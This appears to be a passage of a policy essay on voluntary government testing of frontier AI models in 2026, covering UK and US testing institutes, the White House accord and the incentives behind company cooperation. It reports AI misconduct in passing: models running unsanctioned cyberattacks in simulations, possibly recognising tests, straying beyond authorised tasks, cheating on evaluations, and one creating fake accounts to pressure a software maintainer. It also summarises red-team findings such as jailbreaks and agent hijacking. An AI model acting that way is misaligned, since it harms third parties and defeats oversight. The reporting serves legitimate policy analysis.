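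OpenAI and the institute could both be right, because they gave the model different opportunities to misbehave. A model might learn not to repeat the kind of attack reported in July and still overstep in other ways. On 9 September, OpenAI revised its system card to clarify how the test related to Astra's training and to the break-in. It also added a warning that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. The institute's results later illustrated this.

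The institute tested Astra with the cyber filters off, so the results do not show how often the product on sale would succeed. The institute also acknowledged that Astra may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*).

Before the launch, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks while it strengthened its protections, and it added monitoring that can stop a model's unauthorised actions. But OpenAI attributed these steps to the Hugging Face incident and to its own conclusion that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's internal rules for dangerous capabilities. It is unclear whether the institute's findings changed anything before the launch.

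OpenAI also decided when the precautions were good enough. It measured the model against a framework it had written and concluded that the safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. That conclusion may well have been correct, but no law required OpenAI to get the agreement of an official who had seen the institute's results.

It can be reasonable to publish after a launch, because testers need time to check their work and the developer should have a chance to respond and to fix anything that attackers could exploit. Twenty-five days is fast by the standards of most research, but it is too slow for a company that gave Astra access to its computers in the first week.

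Some results come out only after the models have been released. On 1 December the institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which reports that both models, with their safeguards off, could break into a simulated company network that had no deliberately planted way in. By then GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for almost three months, and GPT-6.2 Astra had come out in November.

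### The model that OpenAI held back

The day the institute published its Astra results, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, where it would have handled more complex tasks with less human help, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, told the Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

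No government finding is publicly known to have contributed to OpenAI's decision to shelve its new model. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) attributes the decision to concerns that researchers raised during internal testing. The results the institute published that day were about the earlier model.

Some government influence is still possible. The Journal reported that GPT-6.1 Astra had trouble staying within authorised tasks, a problem similar to what the institute had found in the model's predecessor. If OpenAI already had the institute's results, its researchers may have looked harder for the same fault because of them. A government institute could also have tested GPT-6.1 Astra in confidence. Without evidence for either, the simplest explanation is that OpenAI's own tests found the problem and its managers acted on those tests.

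OpenAI's decision to give up a planned launch in a very competitive market is good evidence against the view that developers will ignore bad results unless the law makes them act. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on television that pacing the company's progress sometimes meant not training a model at all (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). But OpenAI set the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet, and the company can lower it.

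### Why the known cases may flatter the system

In each of these cases, somebody acted without a legal duty to do so. But they can't be used to estimate how often developers act, because they are only the ones that a company, an institute or a newspaper made public.

Suppose testers report 20 serious problems to developers in a year, and the developers fix 12. They announce 10 of the fixes, since fixing problems quickly makes a company look responsible, but nobody announces the 8 problems that remain. The public hears of 10 problems, all fixed, when the true repair rate is 60%. This is the same selection effect that distorts the choice of models to test. The institutes could correct this by publishing how many serious problems they reported each year and how many the developers resolved, without technical details.

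A legal duty to fix a problem would make little difference when the fix is cheap, because most developers will make it anyway. It matters when the fix would delay a company by months while a competitor is about to launch. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is more impressive because it was presumably expensive, but it is one decision by one company, which was under intense scrutiny after the Hugging Face incident.

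### The White House accord of 29 September 2026

The day after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, President Trump and executives of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a two-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft, which has an agreement with CAISI, did not sign, and neither did Amazon.

The accord handles findings differently, keeping them almost entirely inside the company. Its four layers are internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the company's board. According to Mascellino, the internal team and the auditor report to the committee, which must make sure that any problems get fixed. On paper, this improves on the CAISI agreements because it makes someone responsible for ensuring that repairs are completed.

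However, it is auditing commissioned by the company, not government testing. Auditors and government testers both depend on the developer for access, but only auditors depend on it for fees. No official has to examine the model, and none of the four layers requires anyone to publish the auditor's findings or send them to the government. The auditor also has a different task, and could correctly conclude that a company's controls were working as intended without measuring how much the model could help somebody make a chemical weapon.

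The accord is voluntary and has no penalty for companies that do not follow it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies understood they had to police themselves. Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies were already taking some of its steps or had promised to. The accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law.

Experts who spoke to the Associated Press disagreed about its value. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought it balanced regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including in safety. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, was sceptical of relying so much on self-policing and pointed to the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between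 companies would reduce the risks. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, one of the signatories, said the mechanism for addressing the risks was still under discussion.

### The December deadlines

The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the White House published deadlines that the six companies had agreed on with the administration's Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

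By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and should aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

These dates are useful because they make some failures easy to notice. From 1 January, a journalist can ask each company whether it has hired an auditor, and a refusal to answer would look bad. But hiring an auditor is the easy part, and as Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

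The order of the deadlines is also a little odd, since the auditors are due a month before the standards they will presumably assess. This may help if the auditors can point out gaps in a draft, but an auditor who helped write the standards is less independent when judging them.

### When the government presses without a legal order

There is good evidence that the government has more power over companies' decisions than the word "voluntary" suggests. On 17 July 2026 CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the Trump administration was dictating which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies had previously chosen the early users themselves, Anthropic through its Project Glasswing and OpenAI through a similar programme called Daybreak. Both lists of partners now needed government approval, according to *The White House is now deciding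 who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026).

The White House maintained that participation was voluntary. Two unnamed sources are weak evidence, but their account is plausible. The June executive order already invited developers to work with officials on choosing trusted partners, and a company might find it difficult to overrule the officials after asking for their views.

Refusing a request from officials would be especially difficult that summer. In June the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic take two models offline, so every developer knew that a legal order might follow a polite request. The government is also a large customer, and a company that ignores a finding from CAISI may worry about its next contract even if no official openly threatens it.

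Publicity also gives a government institute leverage. If it publishes an unfavourable result, the developer has to explain it to customers and investors, so the developer has a reason to fix the problem before publication even if nobody can order it to. The British institute can apply this pressure because it still publishes its findings, but CAISI had stopped publishing its research by November.

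Pressure of this sort can make the public safer. If officials privately persuade a company to hold back a dangerous model, the model doesn't hurt anyone outside the company, even if they never learn what happened. But the pressure can assure the public only if outsiders know what the officials were looking for. The text of the August framework is still secret, and officials may approve a partner list based on whether they trust the partners, which has little bearing on whether the model is safe.

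The hypothetical market of 100 models, 20 of them dangerous, shows how much this secrecy matters. If officials held back 80% of the dangerous models and 5% of the safe ones, only 5% of the released models would be dangerous. A customer who knew that officials were doing this could take a release as fairly good news. But if officials held back 20% of the dangerous models and 20% of the safe ones for reasons unrelated to danger, such as diplomacy or favouritism, 20% of the released models would be dangerous, and the customer could learn nothing about a model's safety from its release.

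A customer who thinks the two explanations equally likely has to average them. A dangerous model would have a 50% chance of release (the average of 20% and 80%) and a safe one an 87.5% chance (the average of 95% and 80%). The probability that a released model is dangerous is then

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.875) = 12.5%.

Even if the officials are screening carefully for danger, the customer can only lower their estimate of the risk from 20% to 12.5%, when the true figure is 5%. The customer bears the risk without knowing the true figure, which the officials know at least approximately.

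Informal pressure can also fade without anyone announcing it. Rugaber and colleagues report that on the day Trump signed the accord, he promised that the government would not limit the development of AI or support calls for "guardrails". A customer who had read in July that officials were vetting the users of new models could not tell whether officials were still doing so in October, or whether they had ever vetted the models as well.

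## How access depends on the goodwill of companies and governments

UK AISI depends on American companies for most of the models it tests, and those companies have to stay on good terms with their own government. As a result, the institute lost early access to at least one of the world's most capable models in September 2026. The White House reportedly changed its mind within weeks.

### The British dispute of autumn 2026

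Anthropic launched two versions of a new model on 1 September. Its *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 as the version for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model with looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, available only to vetted users. The nonprofit METR tested the model before release, but the UK AI Security Institute did not. Citing a Financial Times story, Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic had never bypassed the institute before.

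Anthropic's announcement said that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that the company was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. The Cabinet Office told reporters that the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with companies, including Anthropic. The institute's staff could presumably still use Fable 5.1 as customers and attack its safeguards. But they could not warn Anthropic about a problem before the launch or measure the full hacking skill that the safeguards restrict.

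OpenAI was still cooperating at this point. It released GPT-6 Astra two days after Mythos 5.1, and the model's system card has sections on the British institute's tests of its alignment and how well people can monitor it.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy for the president. Politico's sources were a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) reports that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. The evidence for the request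 is therefore fairly good, although it rests on unnamed officials.

The American official told Politico that the White House wanted to secure US systems before companies shared the models with partners, and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged that it did not have access to Anthropic's model.

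If the policy covered every new model, American testers had presumably finished testing Astra before British testers started. It is less certain that the policy explains what happened to Mythos 5.1, because the date of the request is not public. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that the White House's instruction prompted Anthropic to restrict the model, but dates the instruction to September, whereas Anthropic would have had to arrange a pre-release test in August. The most likely explanation is that officials had told Anthropic what they wanted before the launch, which would fit Anthropic's reference to working with the government.

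On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counts the Opus 5.5 release as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Stan is more cautious, relaying Politico's judgment that Anthropic "appears to have agreed so far" and giving only Mythos 5.1 as an example. It is unclear whether OpenAI complied.

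### How much access came back

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the decision. In Butcher's summary, the institute regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. The September reports had not mentioned Google DeepMind, so either the request covered more companies than Politico knew or the Telegraph was listing the institute's usual partners. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, describes the change as permission for American developers to give Britain early access without getting into trouble with the administration. Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately responded to Reuters.

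OpenAI clearly shared a model with AISI, rather than just having permission to do so. On 1 December AISI published its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra with the cyber safeguards switched off. Ordinary customers can't get that version, so OpenAI must have supplied it or turned the safeguards off for the institute. It is less clear whether the testers had it before the public launch on 17 November.

| Model | Launch in 2026 | UK AISI's access |
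|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | None before release |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Tested before release |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Reportedly withheld |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Subject to the request, but OpenAI's response is unclear |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | Tested without cyber safeguards, possibly after release |

Anthropic's position after October is harder to establish. It released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and invited organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for access through programmes it had recently expanded (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). An institute that had to apply as a user would be in a much weaker position than one that received the model before launch.

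### When the developer is willing but its government is not

The argument about selection assumes that the developer decides whether a test takes place. In this episode another government intervened. Both companies had given the institute models before and may well have been willing to do so again.

That June, export controls had already forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (Moon, 2026) reported on 27 June that selected organisations were getting Mythos back with official permission. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that general access followed once Anthropic had a new filter that blocked the jailbreak at issue in over 99% of cases. Unlike the June order, the September request apparently had no legal force, though companies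 had reason to fear that an order might follow.

A request to let American testers go first can leave British testers with no time before launch, even if nobody refuses them access. Suppose a developer has 30 days between finishing a model and launching it. If the Americans take 20 days, the British get 10, and if the Americans take all 30, the British don't get the model until launch day.

The White House's reason for going first has some merit. A model that is unusually good at finding software flaws will also find them in American government systems, and officials might sensibly want to fix those flaws before more people have the model. This supports a short delay more strongly than it supports keeping the model from a close ally's testers until after thousands of customers have it.

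Such interruptions also make a missing test harder to interpret. In the hypothetical market of 100 models, 14 of the 22 untested ones, or 64%, were dangerous. If a foreign government also blocks a fifth of the 78 models that developers would have submitted, without regard to danger, the untested group gains 14.4 safe models and 1.2 dangerous ones. It then has 37.6 models, 15.2 of them dangerous, so the chance that an untested model is dangerous falls to 40%.

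The number of dangerous models that nobody flags rises only slightly, from 15.2 to about 16.2. The larger effect is that more developers with nothing to hide also have untested models, so a developer that is hiding something can let people assume the US government was responsible for the missing test.

Assuming that models are blocked at random is generous, because officials worried about hacking are most likely to hold back the models that are best at it. If the blocked models included all six dangerous ones that developers would have submitted, none of the 20 dangerous models in the market would be flagged.

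### What dependence does to the tester

A tester that needs a company's permission has a reason to avoid annoying it. The tester also has more to lose if the company withdraws. UK AISI would lose a fifth of what it studies if one of five leading developers ended its access, while that developer could still turn to METR or another outside group.

The best evidence that this worry affects what testers write comes from outside government. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in for METR admitted that fear of losing future invitations had influenced some of their drafting. It is reasonable to infer that government testers feel some of the same pressure, because their institute's usefulness depends on being invited back, even though their salaries don't. No government tester has publicly admitted to softening a finding.

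The White House's request explains Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 from the UK agency better than retaliation does. Readers could easily suspect retaliation because the headline of IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) mentions that the agency had earlier caught Mythos 5 using fake identities, but IBTimes UK points out that Anthropic did not link the two. Anthropic also let METR test the new model, even though METR is willing to report unfavorable findings. The two testers differ in nationality, which fits the reported policy.

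The institute has continued to publish its findings. On 28 September, four days after Politico's story, it reported that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks in simulations (29.2% of them, according to Constantin). On 23 October, just after its access to Anthropic's models was reported as restored, AISI (2026) published an investigation of why Mythos 5 had targeted real people during the July incident. In the worst case, the model had submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. Anthropic separately analysed the same behaviour.

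These publications are strong evidence that dependence does not silence testers altogether. They are weaker evidence about whether it affects tone and emphasis, because outsiders can compare a published report only with other published reports.

Company review of drafts can have a similar effect. A developer can reasonably ask to check a report for trade secrets and for details that would help attackers, but this also lets it dispute the conclusions. METR's researchers disclosed that OpenAI had the right to redact non-public information. It is less clear how much say developers have over a government institute's drafts, so any claim that they influence those drafts is an inference.

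Testers also rely on the company to prepare the models they test. SecureBio, a private biosecurity group, received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, about three weeks before launch. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) lists several versions with the same underlying model, including one with the biological filters off and an unreleased one with no biological safeguards. Only OpenAI could make these versions, and a tester without access to the model's internals largely has to trust OpenAI's labels.

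In this case, relying on goodwill worked in everyone's favour. SecureBio found that an early version of the model, with its filters off, rarely refused requests for help evading the screening meant to stop people acquiring dangerous biological material. OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. SecureBio delivered its final report four days before the launch and published a summary 15 days after.

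| Possible effect of dependence | What is documented | What is only inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of losing access | METR's researchers said it influenced some drafting decisions | That government testers soften their findings |
| Limits on publication | OpenAI could redact parts of METR's report, and CAISI stopped publishing research | That companies caused CAISI to stop |
| Company review of drafts | OpenAI's redaction rights over METR's report | That developers change government testers' conclusions |
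| Reliance on company staff and computing | OpenAI prepared SecureBio's test versions and gave METR free computing credits | That the help biased the results |

### Who the American centre answers to

Unlike its British counterpart, CAISI is close to the government that companies want to please, and it may be getting too close. On 12 October Reuters, citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, head of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Commerce Secretary Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to co-manage the centre about six months earlier.

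Cairncross's office reportedly asked companies to hold their models back from the British. If both reports are right, the same official helps run one country's testing centre and can influence when the other country's testers start work.

In an 8 November story carried by ABC News, the Associated Press cited two former government officials who said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics feared that the White House might politicise the centre's decisions, or that the centre might alter or mute its findings to defer to the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such institutions.

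Others told the Associated Press that the centre might gain prominence, and perhaps money, by being closer to the president. A White House official had given The Information a more practical reason, citing problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. When the Associated Press asked the White House specific questions about the centre, the White House replied with a general statement about Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, a report on risks he had commissioned, and American leadership.

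Both sides have a point. An office with $10 million a year and no direct access to the president is easy to ignore, and a warning about a dangerous model is useless if nobody senior reads it. But the centre was already unstable. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director. A scientist there who wanted to publish an awkward result would have little protection.

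It is not known why the centre stopped publishing. Political instruction, the loss of staff or a decision to do more classified work would each explain it. Members of Congress started asking about it in August, before the reported plan to move officials. OpenAI had by then urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support, so at least one of the companies it tests was not trying to deprive it of resources.

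People often call a testing body "independent" without saying whether they mean independent of companies or of the government. The US road safety agency can crash-test a car without the carmaker's consent because it can buy one from a dealer, but the president appoints the agency's head. Similarly, a law could let AI testers demand access to any model while still allowing a minister to suppress the results.

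A different law could do the reverse, giving the director a fixed term, a protected budget and a duty to publish, but no right to see a model that a company wants to withhold. The House bill to establish the American centre falls short on both independence and access, though it would make the centre harder for a commerce secretary to abolish.

UK AISI also lacks both protections. It is a directorate of a government department, and it apparently regained its access because a minister lobbied for it. The minister's support helped the institute in October, but it could make things awkward if the institute has to report something the minister would prefer not to hear.

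### How companies kept their 2023 pledges

Sixteen companies eventually signed eight voluntary commitments that the Biden administration first announced in July 2023. Among other things, they promised to have people inside and outside the company attack their models to look for dangers, to share information about risks, and to protect unreleased model weights from theft.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues wrote a detailed scoring guide for the eight commitments and gave each of sixteen companies credit for conduct it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, but the average was only a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero on this, and the other five averaged about 54%.

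The study measures disclosure, so a company that kept a promise in private would get no credit for it. This is a problem for security promises, because a sensible company does not publish the details of its defences. A score of zero is therefore poor evidence that a company did nothing. Still, a promise that nobody outside the company can check gives the public no assurance, whether or not the company kept it.

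More recently, in October 2026, Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the British institute, told the Guardian that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models, according to Butcher. This is one expert's judgment of the leading companies as a group, but Irving had been in a good position to know. It suggests that the low scores were not due only to discretion.

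The White House accord of September 2026 asked for new voluntary promises. ABC News reported that by early November the administration had still not said how it would monitor them.

### Why companies cooperate anyway

Companies keep handing over models that they could legally withhold. Defenders of voluntary testing attribute this to reputation, repeated dealings and the threat of regulation, and each explanation has some merit.

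Repeated dealings are the easiest to set out. Suppose a developer would gain *g* by refusing one test, and good relations with the testers are worth *b* to it on each later model. Suppose also that the relationship has a probability *p* of lasting from one model to the next, and that a single refusal would end it. The expected value of the future relationship is *b*(*p* + *p*² + *p*³ + …), so the developer does better to cooperate if

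*g* < *bp*/(1 − *p*).

If *p* is 0.9, cooperation survives any temptation worth less than nine times *b*. A developer in that position will tolerate considerable inconvenience and occasional bad publicity. OpenAI's behaviour fits this well. The institute published an unflattering report on GPT-6 Astra in September, and OpenAI still let it test the next version without cyber safeguards.

The same formula shows when goodwill is likely to fail. A developer gains most from refusing a test when the model is dangerous and the launch is valuable, which is when the public most needs the test. Political interference lowers *p*. If companies come to believe that a government may end the arrangement at any time, and *p* drops to 0.5, a gain from refusing of just over *b* is enough to end cooperation.

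The assumption that one refusal ends the relationship is also too strong. When Anthropic left the institute out, the British government responded with a polite sentence about close collaboration. It had little choice, since cutting Anthropic off would have lost the institute access to more models, as developers presumably know.

Concern for their reputation can push developers to grant access that the institute can't compel. The Financial Times and the trade press reported the missing test within nine days of the Mythos 5.1 launch, and Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, wrote of fears about a growing "protectionist" trend among American developers. A company that sells itself as careful will want to avoid such stories. But the press covered this case because Anthropic was known to take part normally. A developer that had never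 let the institute test anything would probably have attracted less attention.

The threat of regulation differs between Britain and the United States. Narayan was preparing in October to announce that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves, and to tighten the rules on reporting AI-related security breaches. Those rules would bind operators of critical infrastructure but not AI developers. A backbench bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain also had supporters, but few such bills become law without the government's help. In Washington, Trump had promised in September not to limit AI development. On 9 October, his new task force announced that developers must report security incidents with their models, which The Straits Times took as a sign that his opposition to binding rules might be softening.

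## What voluntary testing gains in expertise and trust

Developers have given government testers much that no law required, including unfinished safeguards, lists of known weaknesses and many hours of their engineers' time. Defenders of voluntary testing argue that a mandate could not have obtained these things.

Supporters of voluntary testing argue that legislators who write an access law today have to guess what testers will need in two years. A company that resents the law will hand over only what it lists, while a willing company can supply whatever turns out to be useful. The two sides can also change a voluntary agreement as soon as models change, whereas only Congress or Parliament can amend a statute. Supporters also argue that officials who work alongside a developer's engineers learn how its systems fit together, and that a company has less reason to hide a weakness if it won't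 be fined for it. They add that nobody yet knows how to test these models well, so a law passed now could keep requiring tests that researchers have already abandoned.

Different people defend different parts of the case for a voluntary approach. Chris Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. He told a House subcommittee that building on trusted relationships would be "faster and more effective than standing up new institutions from scratch" (*Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, wrote that companies cannot carry out national security evaluations on their own, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The British government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) favours letting regulators respond flexibly over "rigid, one-size-fits-all rules".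 Londoño, of the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed a set of voluntary commitments as a path towards self-regulation, though one that left questions open (*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, 2026).

Most of these defenders speak for developers, or for a government whose testers need developers' consent. That is a reason to check their claims against what has happened so far, and there is now a fair amount of evidence for doing so.

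### The joint work of 2025

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that had signed the first American agreements, described what government testers had done with their systems. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers a security test of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the user, and a longer effort to strengthen safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) mainly covers tests of the filters the company uses to block harmful requests and answers.

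| Work | What the testers received | Kinds of flaw they found | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI on ChatGPT Agent | Early access, then the released product | Two flaws that could let an attacker control the agent's session and impersonate the user | Within one business day |
| UK AISI on OpenAI's biological safeguards | Prototypes, versions without safeguards, internal policies, the reasoning of the monitoring models | More than a dozen reported weaknesses, including configuration errors and ways round the monitors | Engineering fixes, changes to enforcement and retrained filters, with no times given |
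| CAISI and UK AISI on Anthropic's filters | Several early versions, unprotected models, design documents, known weaknesses, live filter scores | Hidden instructions, disguised requests and jailbreaks that worked widely | Patches and one redesign, with no times given |

CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent illustrates what skilled testers add. The team used early access to understand the product's design, then attacked the released version in July 2025. It found two flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. The team then combined them with a weakness specific to AI agents and produced an attack that worked about half the time. An inspector with a statutory checklist might have stopped after concluding that the flaws were useless. But customers were already using the product, so the fix came too late to protect the earliest users.

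UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts, built special configurations in response to the testers' results, and met them about once a week. The testers repeatedly attacked prototypes, and OpenAI strengthened them between attacks. By OpenAI's account, the institute thought the safeguards were substantially stronger by the end. Finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that works for a wide range of harmful requests, now took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user who tried it.

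Anthropic was in daily contact with the testers during critical phases. When the testers found a universal jailbreak that Anthropic's filters missed, the company redesigned the architecture of its safeguards because a patch would have fixed only that vulnerability.

The institutes confirmed the outline of this. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credits CAISI's research with "concrete security improvements". The AI Security Institute wrote in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that it had needed the non-public tools and safeguard details that both companies supplied. But both institutes referred readers to the companies' own posts for details. So most of what the public knows about this work comes from the companies whose products had the flaws, and the only repair time they give is very short. Their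 accounts are still fairly credible, because the companies admitted embarrassing weaknesses and the testers publicly endorsed the accounts.

By December the British total had grown to more than 30 models, according to *Our 2025 year in review* by Beaumont (2025), the director of the AI Security Institute. Beaumont also wrote that the institute's biosecurity work with OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed "dozens of vulnerabilities". The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a 40-fold difference in the effort needed to break the safeguards of two models released six months apart. Joint testing may have contributed to that difference, but a comparison of two models cannot separate the testers' help from the developers' own work. The institute had also found flaws in every system it tested.

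Federal law lets bank examiners thoroughly examine all of a bank's affairs. A similar clause could entitle AI testers to any document, prototype or configuration they reasonably request, so a statute would not need to list each thing the companies handed over. Effort is much harder to require by law, because a company can obey an access law and still answer every question slowly, in writing, through its lawyers. In the 2025 work, OpenAI's weekly meetings and custom-built test versions most clearly depended on goodwill.

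That goodwill was fairly easy to offer, however, because both companies wanted their safeguards to hold, and government specialists helped them by finding weaknesses. Neither account describes a finding that threatened to delay a launch. A developer that freely shares prototypes of its filters may be much less forthcoming about a dangerous skill that it can't remove from its model without spoiling the product.

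### What officials learn, and who hears about it

Governments know things about weapons and spying that companies do not, and joint work lets each side use what the other knows. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for America's nuclear weapons stockpile, on a filter for conversations about nuclear weapons. Anthropic soon began running the filter on real conversations, where it seemed to work well, according to the company's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*. Anthropic also planned to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum.

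Officials can then use what they have learned to assess models from developers who never volunteered. In the summer of 2026, AISI compared open-weight models with closed ones. It found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. In July, AISI and CAISI jointly assessed another Chinese model, Kimi K3, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models. Testers who had worked only with open models would have known less about the closed models used for comparison.

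Some of the 2026 work also reached parts of companies that a law about product releases would not have covered. In May AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft on dangerous capabilities, safeguards and society's resilience to AI. In July it published early lessons from attacking the internal monitors that leading developers use to watch their own models. This access is valuable because many of that summer's incidents happened inside companies.

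The benefit to the rest of government is less clear. Meserole told Congress that the hacking skills of the newest models should not have surprised anyone. In early 2025, researchers had forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill, would rise from roughly 60% to 87% in a year. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored around 80%, and Mythos later scored 93%. Yet Meserole also said that policymakers had been largely unaware of the trend. When Anthropic announced Mythos, the American testers had held agreements with two leading developers for almost 20 months. If officials elsewhere in government were still surprised, little of the testers' expertise had reached them.

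CAISI also loses expertise when its scientists leave, and a voluntary agreement does nothing to keep them. To learn about new models and retain that knowledge, the agency needs access to the models, time with the engineers who built them, and salaries that keep good staff. A statute could provide the access and the salaries, and compulsory testing would give the staff more models to learn from.

### Changing terms and unfinished tests

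Voluntary agreements change faster than laws. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent was a new kind of project for a partnership that had previously concentrated on measuring dangerous skills, and it did not require a vote. NIST said in May 2026 that it had drafted its agreements to be flexible enough to keep up with advances in AI. But this flexibility also lets either side abandon an arrangement within a week, as British testers discovered that September.

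The worry about premature rules is well founded. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in every cyber capability evaluation it ran. It had also found that a test's computing budget affects how fast the field appears to advance. The July incident, in which agents attacked real people and organisations, happened during one of AISI's own tests.

Suppose a 2024 law had banned releasing any model that scored above 20% on a named hacking benchmark with a fixed computing budget. By 2026, a dangerous model might have scored below 20% because the budget was too small, and a harmless one might have scored above it by cheating. Officials would still have had to enforce the limit, even if they knew the score had become meaningless.

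This is a good argument against writing a particular test into law, but a weak one against mandates in general, because a statute can require a company to submit a model and leave the choice of test to the institute. Flexible testing also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a revised test is better or just easier, unless they can follow the changes. When CAISI announced its 2026 agreements, Devin Lynch, a former official at the Office of the National Cyber Director, wrote that the centre would need to define and publish what it was testing for, as Cybersecurity Dive reported.

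### The "kick the tires" proposal

On the day NIST announced those agreements, Ball and Frazier (2026) proposed a way to make voluntary testing lead to action. Their Lawfare article, *Kicking the Tires*, suggested a short voluntary testing period before the launch of any model with materially new capabilities. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank where Dean Ball is a senior fellow, also published the piece.

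The Trump administration was then considering a review system that would give the government first access to powerful models. Ball and Frazier doubted that the president could compel developers to take part. They thought courts would probably reject the stretched readings of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act that compulsion would require. President Biden had relied on the Defense Production Act to require AI testing, but that law mostly concerns the supply of goods for national defence. It lets officials inspect companies' books and assess industrial capacity, but Ball and Frazier argue that none of its powers clearly covers forcing a company to disclose a model.

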